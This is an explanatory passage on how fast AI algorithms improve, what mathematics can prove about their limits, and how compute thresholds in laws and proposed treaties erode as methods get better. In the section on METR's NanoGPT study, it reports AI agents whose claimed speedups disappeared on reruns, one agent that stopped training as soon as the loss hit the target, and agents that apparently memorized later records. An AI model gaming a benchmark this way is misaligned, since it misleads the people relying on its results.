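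Fixed compute would also reduce the benefit of methods whose savings, like the Transformer's, appear to grow with the size of training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would halve r, for example from 1.4 to 0.7, which is the difference between the accelerating and slowing columns of the table above. Forethought considers it very plausible that this could prevent a self-sustaining acceleration. The suggested halving is close to the effect found in the reconstruction of past progress in language models.

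Forethought is less worried about training data. Developers can now pay experts for better data, but AI systems that outperform every expert would have to produce better examples themselves, which is harder. They would also have less material about their own inventions to learn from, whereas today's models learned about the Transformer from an enormous number of human explanations and programs. Forethought argues that such obstacles slow every doubling by about the same proportion. If each doubling took 50% longer, the times for r = 1.4 would be 18, 14.8 and 12.1 months, still getting shorter. This assumes the proportion stays constant. If good data became harder to produce with every doubling, r would fall too.

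### How well AI systems improve algorithms

METR's July 2026 study of the NanoGPT speedrun compares the cost of progress by people and by AI agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own). Two contestants told METR they had spent about 142 hours on six records, which together improved the training time by 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record, then raised the results by 58% to align them with the contestants' own estimates. Its final estimate was about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This excludes earlier published research by others and much of the time contestants spent thinking about and discussing ideas.

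The cost of a 1% improvement stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. That would mean ideas were not getting harder to find, so β would be close to 0 and r extremely high. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its totals for the whole contest suggest that ideas did get harder to find. The first $50,000 of labor produced most of the speedup, and the next $200,000 reduced the time by a further 57%. A fivefold increase in cumulative effort therefore made training 2.3 times faster, which implies an r of about 0.5. Although the contest has complete public records, this estimate depends on which work is counted. The early contestants mostly copied published techniques, and counting the work behind those techniques would raise r.

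METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to improve on the March 2026 record. For each model it calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human contestants would achieve the same improvement. Agents do better than people below that budget but worse above it, because they quickly run out of ideas. Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain if it finds the same improvements again.

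The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with about 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their programs. An agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the best result will pick out lucky runs, so METR tested each claimed improvement at least 40 times.

Some of the remaining gains were also fragile. For example, one agent stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target. The contest's maintainer estimated that he could accept changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He described most of the agents' work as adjusting settings. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, agents appeared to have memorized contestants' later improvements, so METR did not use those results.

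The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. At $1,000 per 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. All of these are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of labor METR attributes to the whole contest. The runs were inefficient, with experiments accounting for about 70 to 90% of the cost in most of them. However, METR expects that cheaper experiments would not greatly increase the largest speedup the agents could find. The study measured agents working alone, so it doesn't rule out that AI helps people work much faster.

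Other evidence suggests that AI helps more, but it is harder to convert into an estimate of algorithmic progress. METR lists AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, among the AI systems that have improved on leading solutions. It cautions that the human effort needed to match these results is hard to judge and that developers tend to report successes. Self-reported estimates of how much AI increases researchers' productivity range from about 2-fold in METR's work to about 4-fold in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study of OpenAI's programming tool Codex, which found that the tool's contributors completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in spring 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Such code may speed up experiments, but writing more of it doesn't necessarily produce better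 algorithms. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, concludes that the existing evidence is not enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop.

### A simulation with two conditions

The calculation with r = 0.7 and r = 1.4 assumed that AI does all the research. Tadepalli instead asks whether progress could keep accelerating while people still do some tasks, with compute and the number of people fixed. In his model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do hold back research. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks. Acceleration therefore requires a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

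For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human needs. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. Using the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. This gives a return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), compared with 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency.

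Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from a period when people did most of the research. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs would together remove 24%. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

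His central rate of efficiency progress is a weighted average of very different measurements. Half the weight goes to the 3.2-fold yearly fall in the cost of running open-weight models. The rest is split equally among the statistical estimates for language models and image recognition and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that does not depend on scale, which is only 1.09-fold a year. Leaving out this last figure would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26. But the fall in running costs may come largely from distilling ever larger models, as Byrnes suggests, and that source of progress could run out if compute were fixed. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

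### Dividing research among many workers

Models of this kind also assume that doubling the research workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design changes, carry them out and test them in sequence. Similarly, if an improvement to a language model requires three training runs of a month each, with each run designed from the results of the one before, it takes at least three months, however many researchers work on it.

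Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort can be useful at one time. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise this limit, as do faster chips, which shorten each experiment. With the limit, an r above 1 is still necessary for acceleration but no longer sufficient. Trammell describes three cases in which AI does all the research and r is high enough that progress would accelerate without the limit. If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, it has no effect. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology improves, progress still accelerates, but more gradually. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

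Automated researchers could be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with all of the original's knowledge and can share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in the useful size of a research team. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied group. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same amount of time to improve a program such as NanoGPT. This would show at what size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

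## What mathematics can and cannot rule out

An equation for research effort can predict how fast efficiency will rise, but not where it must stop. Finding that limit requires proving a lower bound, which is a minimum number of steps that any algorithm of a stated kind must take to do the job. The largest speedup still possible is the number of steps the best known algorithm takes, divided by the lower bound.

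### A floor for sorting

Suppose a program sorts n names by comparing two of them at a time. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can produce at most 2ᵏ different sequences of outcomes. The names can arrive in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and each order needs a different rearrangement. If two orders led to the same outcomes, the program would rearrange both in the same way and get at least one of them wrong. So 2ᵏ must be at least n!, which means some order of the names requires at least log₂(n!) comparisons.

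A program that sorts names by comparing two at a time sometimes needs three comparisons to sort three names, because the names can arrive in six orders and two comparisons can distinguish only four. By the same reasoning, sorting a million names takes at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than 18.95 million, so no future program that sorts by comparing pairs can reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by more than about 2.5%.

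The proof covers only programs that sort by comparing items. Counting sort instead tallies how often each value occurs. Sherry and Thompson give its running time as 4n steps for n items, so it can sort a million whole numbers between one and a million in about 4 million steps. Programmers can get below a lower bound by using an operation that its proof doesn't cover.

### Few problems have a useful floor

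Proofs as tight as the one for sorting are rare. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that almost every yes-or-no question about n bits needs a circuit of about 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are far more such questions than small circuits. For 100 bits, that is about 10²⁸ gates. But his argument doesn't identify which questions are hard. As of 2022, no one had proved that satisfiability, or any other question whose answers are easy to check, needs more than about 3.1n gates, which is 310 gates for 100 bits.

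Bounds for arithmetic are similarly weak. The permanent of an n by n table is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing one entry from every row and column. The best known methods take about n × 2ⁿ operations, or 32 billion for a 30 by 30 table. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the complexity theorist Aaronson says a new lower bound on the order of n² log log n is the result that excites him most in a recent batch. For the same table, that formula gives about 2,000, roughly twice the 900 entries a program has to read.

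The best-known open question of this kind is whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the problems, including satisfiability, for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but no one has proved it. A proof would not set a practical limit on speedup, because it would concern the hardest inputs as they grow without limit, and solvers already handle many large problems that arise in practice.

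Researchers often settle for conditional bounds, which assume an unproven hypothesis. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other, and the textbook method for computing it takes on the order of n² steps. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that a method taking n^1.99 steps would lead to a way to solve satisfiability faster than a widely used hypothesis allows. Their result is a good reason not to spend years looking for such a method, but one could still exist if the hypothesis is false.

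Strong unconditional bounds exist for some problems, but they may not apply to the cases people care about. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to work out who wins a chess position on an n by n board grows exponentially with some power of n. This places no limit on programs for the ordinary 8 by 8 board, which has a finite number of positions, so a program with a large enough table could look up the result of any position in one step.

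### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation in training a neural network, and its best known algorithm is still far from the best lower bound. The product of two n by n matrices has n² entries, and the schoolbook method computes each as a sum of n products, for n³ multiplications in total. Any method has to produce all n² entries, so the exponent of n in the operation count cannot be below 2.

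For two 2 by 2 matrices with rows (a, b), (c, d) and (e, f), (g, h), the schoolbook method needs eight products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven:

m₁ = (a + d)(e + h), m₂ = (c + d)e, m₃ = a(f − h), m₄ = d(g − e), m₅ = (a + b)h, m₆ = (c − a)(e + f), m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top right entry of the answer, for example, should be af + bh. It equals m₃ + m₅, because the ah terms cancel. The other entries are m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, m₂ + m₄ and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆.

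The formulas never swap the order of two factors, so they still work when the letters stand for blocks of a larger matrix. A program can split each matrix into four blocks, do seven block multiplications, and do each of those the same way. Doubling n then multiplies the number of products by 7 instead of 8, so the exponent is log₂ 7, which Chan's (2020) *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* gives as about 2.808. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives 282 million products, compared with 1.07 billion for the schoolbook method.

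The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest exponent that algorithms can reach or approach. The table shows some of the upper bounds on ω listed in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026), followed by OpenAI's bound from October 2026. The last column compares n³ with n raised to the new exponent, ignoring constant factors.

| Year | Upper bound on ω | Reduction for n = 1 million |
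|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | 14 |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 740 |
| 1986 | 2.479 | 1,300 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 5,600 |
| 2012 | 2.3729 | 5,800 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 5,900 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 32,000 |

Between 1990 and August 2026, the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent fell by only 0.0043. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) set the August record, using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to refine the search. Zadeh then lowered the bound by another 0.000018 by adjusting more than 200,000 numbers, which would reduce the work of multiplying million-by-million matrices by about 0.02%.

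All these records came from refining one approach. Researchers start with a bundle of products that takes unusually little computation, combine many copies of it, and show that the result contains large matrix products. The more matrix multiplication they can extract, the lower the exponent. *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, Duan and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that this approach, with the bundle everyone was using, cannot lower the exponent below 2.3078.

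OpenAI's proof got past that barrier. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) traces the advance to overcoming an obstacle from the 1980s. In a bundle that Strassen studied, one index labeled rows in some pieces and columns in others, so researchers could not join the pieces into a single large matrix product. Strassen had to discard part of the structure and obtained an upper bound of 2.479 on the exponent. The new technique joins the pieces with an overhead that becomes negligible as the number of copies grows. Li calculates that applying this step alone to Strassen's bundle gives a bound of 2.322, which is lower than every refinement of the next four decades.

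To reach 2.25, OpenAI switched to a different bundle, the multiplication of polynomials. Multiplying a + bx by c + dx takes only three products, ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), instead of the four used in the standard method. Subtracting the first two from the third gives ad + bc, the coefficient of x. With q coefficients in each polynomial, 2q − 1 products can replace q².

Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, have since extended OpenAI's proof from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. The original proof established the exponent without constructing an algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit one. According to *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026), the upper and lower bounds on the exponent meet at exactly 2 when one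 matrix is narrow enough, for example when an n by n matrix multiplies one with n rows and √n columns.

### Why the fastest methods stay on paper

Strassen's formulas use 18 additions where the schoolbook method uses 4. When the matrix entries are single numbers, saving one multiplication is not worth 14 extra additions. If the entries are instead blocks of side m, the saved multiplication takes about 2m³ operations and the extra additions take 14m², so Strassen's method needs fewer operations once m reaches about 8. The threshold on a real machine is higher because the additions also move data in and out of memory. Strassen's method can also accumulate larger rounding errors.

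According to Quanta Magazine (2022), the methods behind the later exponents have such huge constant factors that they would be faster only on impractically large matrices. The reductions in the table are therefore not speedups anyone could obtain today.

Separately, researchers look for better formulas for small matrices. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices in 49 products. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a scheme that uses complex numbers and needs 48. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) soon removed the need for complex numbers, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gave a more accurate version. Applying a 48-product scheme repeatedly to blocks gives an exponent of 2.792 and, for matrices of side 1,024, uses about 10% fewer products than Strassen's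 method.

This was the first improvement since 1969 only if we exclude two earlier results, a qualification some reports omitted. Abraham Waksman needed only 46 products in 1970, but his method assumes that xy equals yx, which is true of numbers but not of blocks, so a program cannot apply it repeatedly. Researchers had also reached 47 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The minimum for 2 by 2 matrices is seven products, but Alman and colleagues note that the minimum for 3 by 3 matrices is still unknown.

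### A claimed floor of 9/4

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a preprint claiming that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4, so that no algorithm can improve on the October exponent. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* outlines the argument, which starts from a network that sorts a list and compares neighbors to detect repeats. An exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress many such networks into a single network smaller than a proved minimum for the same task. Aaronson was less surprised by the value 9/4 than by the prospect of a proof that ω exceeds 2.

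The claim needs more checking than the October result. OpenAI has translated a proof of the exponent into Lean, a language in which software can verify each step. Kasanmascheff reports that the Lean version allows division, while *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that it does not. The difference should matter little, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not help in this kind of calculation over the usual number systems. By November 26, no outside mathematician had published an assessment. Xataka reports that OpenAI withdrew three other papers in October over a sign error. In September, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claimed that ω is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's claim.

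Even if the proof holds, it does not rule out large improvements at practical sizes. It gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each n, though OpenAI has not formalized this part. For n = 1,024 the bound is about 3 million, roughly a hundredth of what Strassen's method uses. For n = 4 it is 12, compared with 48 in the best known general scheme.

A lower bound on exact matrix multiplication would limit AI training even less. The usual estimate of training compute, 6ND, already assumes schoolbook multiplication, and the progress measured in language models came mostly from needing fewer or smaller multiplications. Developers could still find networks that need fewer matrix products.

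OpenAI makes a similar claim for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. The standard fast method, which dates from 1965, takes on the order of N log N operations for N samples. According to Kasanmascheff, OpenAI's second preprint describes circuits that come close to N√(log N) and proves that none can do better by more than a constant factor. For a million samples, log₂ N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. If the claim is right, the standard method is not optimal, but the possible gain at that size is only about 4.5-fold before constant factors.

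### Problems with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. For any computable function r, however fast it grows, there is a computable yes-or-no problem for which every program P that solves it can be improved on by another program Q that also solves it. On all but finitely many inputs, r(time taken by Q) is at most the time taken by P.

If r(t) = 2ᵗ and P needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on some input, Q needs at most 1,000, unless the input is one of the exceptions. The theorem applies to Q as well, so a third program needs at most 10 steps and a fourth at most about 3. This can't continue forever on one input, because every program takes at least one step. The exceptions must therefore include any given input at some point in the chain, and they may include every input anyone will ever use.

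Blum's speedup theorem applies to some problems, which Blum constructed for the proof, and does not imply that every program can be made much faster. For example, no program can find the maximum subarray faster than the linear algorithm by more than a constant factor. Blum later proved that, for large enough speedups, no general procedure can turn the slower program into the faster one.

Matrix multiplication may show a much milder form of the same effect. In 1982 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved that any algorithm in a broad class can be replaced by one with a slightly smaller exponent. Algorithms in this class can therefore approach the limit ω but never reach it.

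### A search that is optimal and useless

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a nearly opposite result for problems whose solutions are easy to check. His universal search runs every possible program at once and tests each one's output. A program ℓ bits long gets 2^(−ℓ) of the running time. If some program of that length finds and checks a solution in t steps, universal search finishes within about 2^ℓ × t steps.

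The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program's length and not on the size of the problem, so universal search is as fast as the best program for the task, up to a constant factor. But that constant can be enormous. A program of only 125 characters has 1,000 bits, which makes the factor about 10³⁰¹, and even a 100-bit program gives a factor of about 10³⁰.

In this sense, computer scientists have had an optimal algorithm for finding satisfying assignments since 1973. Every solver since then improves on it by at most a constant factor, and all the progress that made solvers useful falls within that factor. Developers therefore can't use theory that ignores constants to work out how much practical progress remains.

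### Why no one has proved a floor for training

A lower bound needs an exact statement of the problem. Sorting has one, because a correct answer is defined for every possible list. No one can write down a similar definition of good English, a correct medical diagnosis or a useful computer program. Developers use a finite test or a sample of text instead, and a program that stores the answers can pass a finite test without any training.

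The same difficulty applies to the model itself. Training a billion-parameter model can take 10²⁰ FLOP, but once the model exists, a program that writes out its parameters can reproduce it in a few billion steps. A proof that rules out such shortcuts would have to specify what the programmer may know beforehand, and algorithmic progress consists largely of expanding that knowledge.

Irreducible error limits how good predictions can become, but it doesn't limit how little compute a model needs to approach that level. No method can predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time, and text also contains choices that no reader could foresee. The constant E in a scaling law stands for this part of the loss. Researchers estimate E by fitting curves to existing models, so a different kind of model might achieve a lower loss than the estimate.

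Sample-complexity results set a minimum number of examples that a learner needs. If one of 2ᵏ rules is correct and each example reveals only a yes or a no, no learner can always identify the rule with fewer than k examples, by the same counting argument as for sorting. Noise raises this minimum. Estimating the bias of a coin to within one percentage point takes around 10,000 flips, and halving the error takes four times as many.

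These limits depend on what the learner assumes and how it gets its data. If a designer can exclude all but 1,024 of the rules in advance, ten well-chosen examples may be enough. A learner looking for a cutoff between one and a million needs about 20 answers if it can choose which numbers to ask about, because each answer can halve the range. If the numbers are drawn at random, it would typically need on the order of a million to find the exact cutoff. Better network designs and better training data can change both the learner's assumptions and the way it gets its data, so a bound proved for one learner may not hold for a later one.

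The need to learn facts that don't follow from one another sets a firmer limit. To reproduce a billion such yes-or-no facts, a model must take in at least a billion bits. That minimum is tiny next to a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Gains with a plain ceiling

Some limits on implementation improvements are easy to prove. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Byrnes, points out that chip utilization cannot exceed 100% and that developers cannot store a number in less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that better implementation could speed up training on fixed hardware about 20-fold from a careless starting point, and perhaps 3-fold if the easy improvements have already been made.

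Suppose a developer raises utilization from 40% to 100%, cuts every number from 16 bits to one, and gains speed in proportion to both. The total speedup is 2.5 × 16, or 40-fold, which is just over three years of progress at 3-fold a year. Compressing many parameters together can bring the average below one bit, but that mainly saves memory. The calculation also already assumes that models work as well with one-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

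### The human brain

People often cite the brain as evidence that much more efficient learning is possible. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is, more likely than not, enough to match the brain's performance. Thirty years at that rate comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 40 times as much, and the model still could not do many things that an adult can.

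Comparing computation gives weak evidence, because Carlsmith considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible for the brain. The brain's lifetime total could therefore be anywhere from 4,000 times smaller than Llama's training compute to more than twice as large. Comparing data gives much stronger evidence. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many.

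One objection is that words are only a small part of a child's data, since children also see, touch and experiment. But children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, which suggests that the volume of visual data doesn't explain the difference. Another objection is that part of Llama's data went into learning a range of facts that no single person has learned. It can answer questions about law, chemistry and programming in several languages.

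The most serious objection is that evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. If that counts as training, the brain is no longer an example of learning with little computation. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, or at most 750 megabytes, while Llama's parameters take up about 800 gigabytes, so the genome can't contain anything like a trained model of that size. It could contain a very good learning procedure. A developer who discovered such a procedure could use it without repeating the search, though the search might still take an enormous amount of computation.

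The brain also runs on different hardware, with memory and processing in the same place, and imitating its operations on a chip may take a lot of computation. At best, the comparison shows that some amount of computation and data is enough for human abilities. Like Strassen's algorithm, it gives an upper bound on what the task requires, and a better method could need less.

### No proved ceiling and no ceiling

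There is certainly a limit to how far better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a fixed result. If a result takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, the requirement would reach a single operation after 25 years of falling 10-fold a year, or after 52 years at 3-fold a year. The trend has to end well before then, but nobody can prove how much earlier, which is why Cotra had to assume a limit in her forecast. This argument doesn't apply to frontier progress, because the result developers are trying to reach keeps changing.

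Without a proof, people have to judge from experience how close algorithms are to their maximum efficiency. Byrnes describes two views. According to the first, researchers who pursue a goal in machine learning quickly come close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, and stay there until a new paradigm replaces the old approach. According to the second, thousands more person-years of research would still make the same approach orders of magnitude more efficient. Byrnes favors the first view and thinks his low estimate of progress since the Transformer supports it, though he doesn't consider the evidence very strong.

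Slow progress is an unreliable sign of a limit. The upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent barely moved in the 36 years before October 2026, then fell by 0.12 within weeks. The lack of a proved limit was an equally poor guide to how far progress could go. Many researchers had conjectured that the exponent was 2 because nobody could show otherwise, and they were wrong if OpenAI's November proof is correct.

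## Rules that limit computing, and how algorithmic progress weakens them

No one has proved a minimum amount of computing for training, so no one can be sure that a dangerous AI model will always need a large amount. Under several laws, training compute nevertheless determines which models get extra scrutiny, and some researchers want a treaty that bans training above a fixed number of FLOP. As methods improve, developers can train more capable models without crossing these thresholds.

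### Why regulators count FLOP

Regulators care about what a model can do, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn this only after training or even after release. A developer can, however, calculate training compute in advance. By the 6ND approximation, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, while raising the parameter count to 120 billion brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers are expected under the EU's AI Act to know before they finish a model that it will pass the threshold.

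A compute threshold also spares most developers, since only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. But compute is only a rough measure of capability. Mertens and colleagues found that some models used compute 41 times as efficiently as others from the same period, so a model well below a threshold can outperform one above it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends using compute thresholds as an initial filter to decide which models need closer scrutiny, and not basing high-stakes decisions on them.

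### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Rescinded in January 2025 |

None of these rules caps computing. They require developers above the line to do things such as assess risks or report to the government.

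Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU AI Act's text as of July 2026, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". A developer can contest the resulting classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law can therefore still cover a more efficient model trained with less compute, but only if someone notices it.

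Article 51 also directs the Commission to amend the threshold when technology changes, and gives "algorithmic improvements" as an example. It doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as singling out the most advanced models. Frontier training compute has grown 5-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold with that aim would rise 125-fold in three years, to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability would have to fall, reaching 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years if methods improve 3-fold a year. That is less than 1/3,000 of the threshold for the most advanced models.

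Political pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted this to ease the burden on local firms. By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ FLOP and the Commission had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The July 2026 text still has the original figure.

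### Three years of erosion

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. The table shows how many FLOP it would take after three years at each of three published rates of progress. The last column is based on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days.

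| Yearly factor | What the rate describes | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pre-training compute for a given loss | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| 10 | Software progress, including post-training | 10²² | 7 days |
| 60 | Catching up with an existing model | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 49 minutes |

Today the same job would take those chips 20 years.

The last row is hard to believe. Gundlach estimates that GPT-2 took about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train in 2019, so the row implies that a twentieth of that compute would reproduce a model that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP. The rate was measured over a short period, partly by comparing efficient developers with inefficient ones, and probably can't continue for three years. If the requirement fell 20-fold a year, the rate Scher expected for the year after his study, it would still drop to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP after three years, or about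 a day on the 16 chips.

Which rate of progress matters depends on the risk. For a capability that no model yet has, it is the rate of frontier progress. The first developer to reach such a capability will probably be above the threshold, even if the threshold never changes, because leading training runs are growing 5-fold a year. For the spread of an existing capability, the rate of catch-up progress matters, because later developers can copy published methods and distill the original model. An unchanged threshold can therefore keep catching the first model with each new dangerous capability while missing later models with the same capability.

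Thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses when answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting models compute for longer before they answer. The EU rule counts all computation used for training, including reinforcement learning, but not the computation a model uses to reason at length for a user.

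A regulator could address this by setting the threshold in effective compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists among the alternative metrics. But someone would have to decide how much efficiency has improved since the threshold was set. After three years, a limit of 10²⁵ effective FLOP could mean 3.7 × 10²³ physical FLOP or 10²², depending on which of the first two rates in the table the regulator accepted. If the regulator chose the limit of 10²², a developer just above it would have good grounds to challenge that choice in court.

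### Wider access and a moving frontier

Efficiency gains help large developers as well as small ones. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish an access effect, which lets more people afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which gives developers who could already afford that level something better.

Suppose a large developer can use 1,000 times as much compute as a small one, and both use the same methods. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the small developer reaches any given level ln 1,000 / ln g years after the large one, which by then has advanced beyond it. The lag is 6.3 years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, 3 years at 10-fold and 1.7 years at 60-fold.

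Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first at the largest developers and spread later. Overseeing those developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and governments can use the delay to prepare defenses. A company whose model finds software vulnerabilities, for example, could help fix them before weaker models can exploit them. Preparing defenses works less well where attack is much easier than defense, as it may be in biotechnology.

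The delay can be longer or shorter than the formula implies. It lengthens when leading developers increase their budgets faster than others and keep some methods secret, as they have done. Cheaper chips shorten it. If the leader publishes its model's parameters, or someone steals them, there is no delay, because others can use the model without training anything. The advantage also shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can now improve accuracy very little on that task.

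### Proposals to restrict algorithmic research

A treaty banning large training runs would have a harder problem than the EU law, because it would have to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have since drafted an agreement with more detailed limits. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until developers can build it safely, which they think may take decades.

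Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared facility.

The ban is set below current practice to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The margin is therefore a factor of 3, which algorithmic progress would use up in a year at 3-fold a year, or in under six months at 10-fold.

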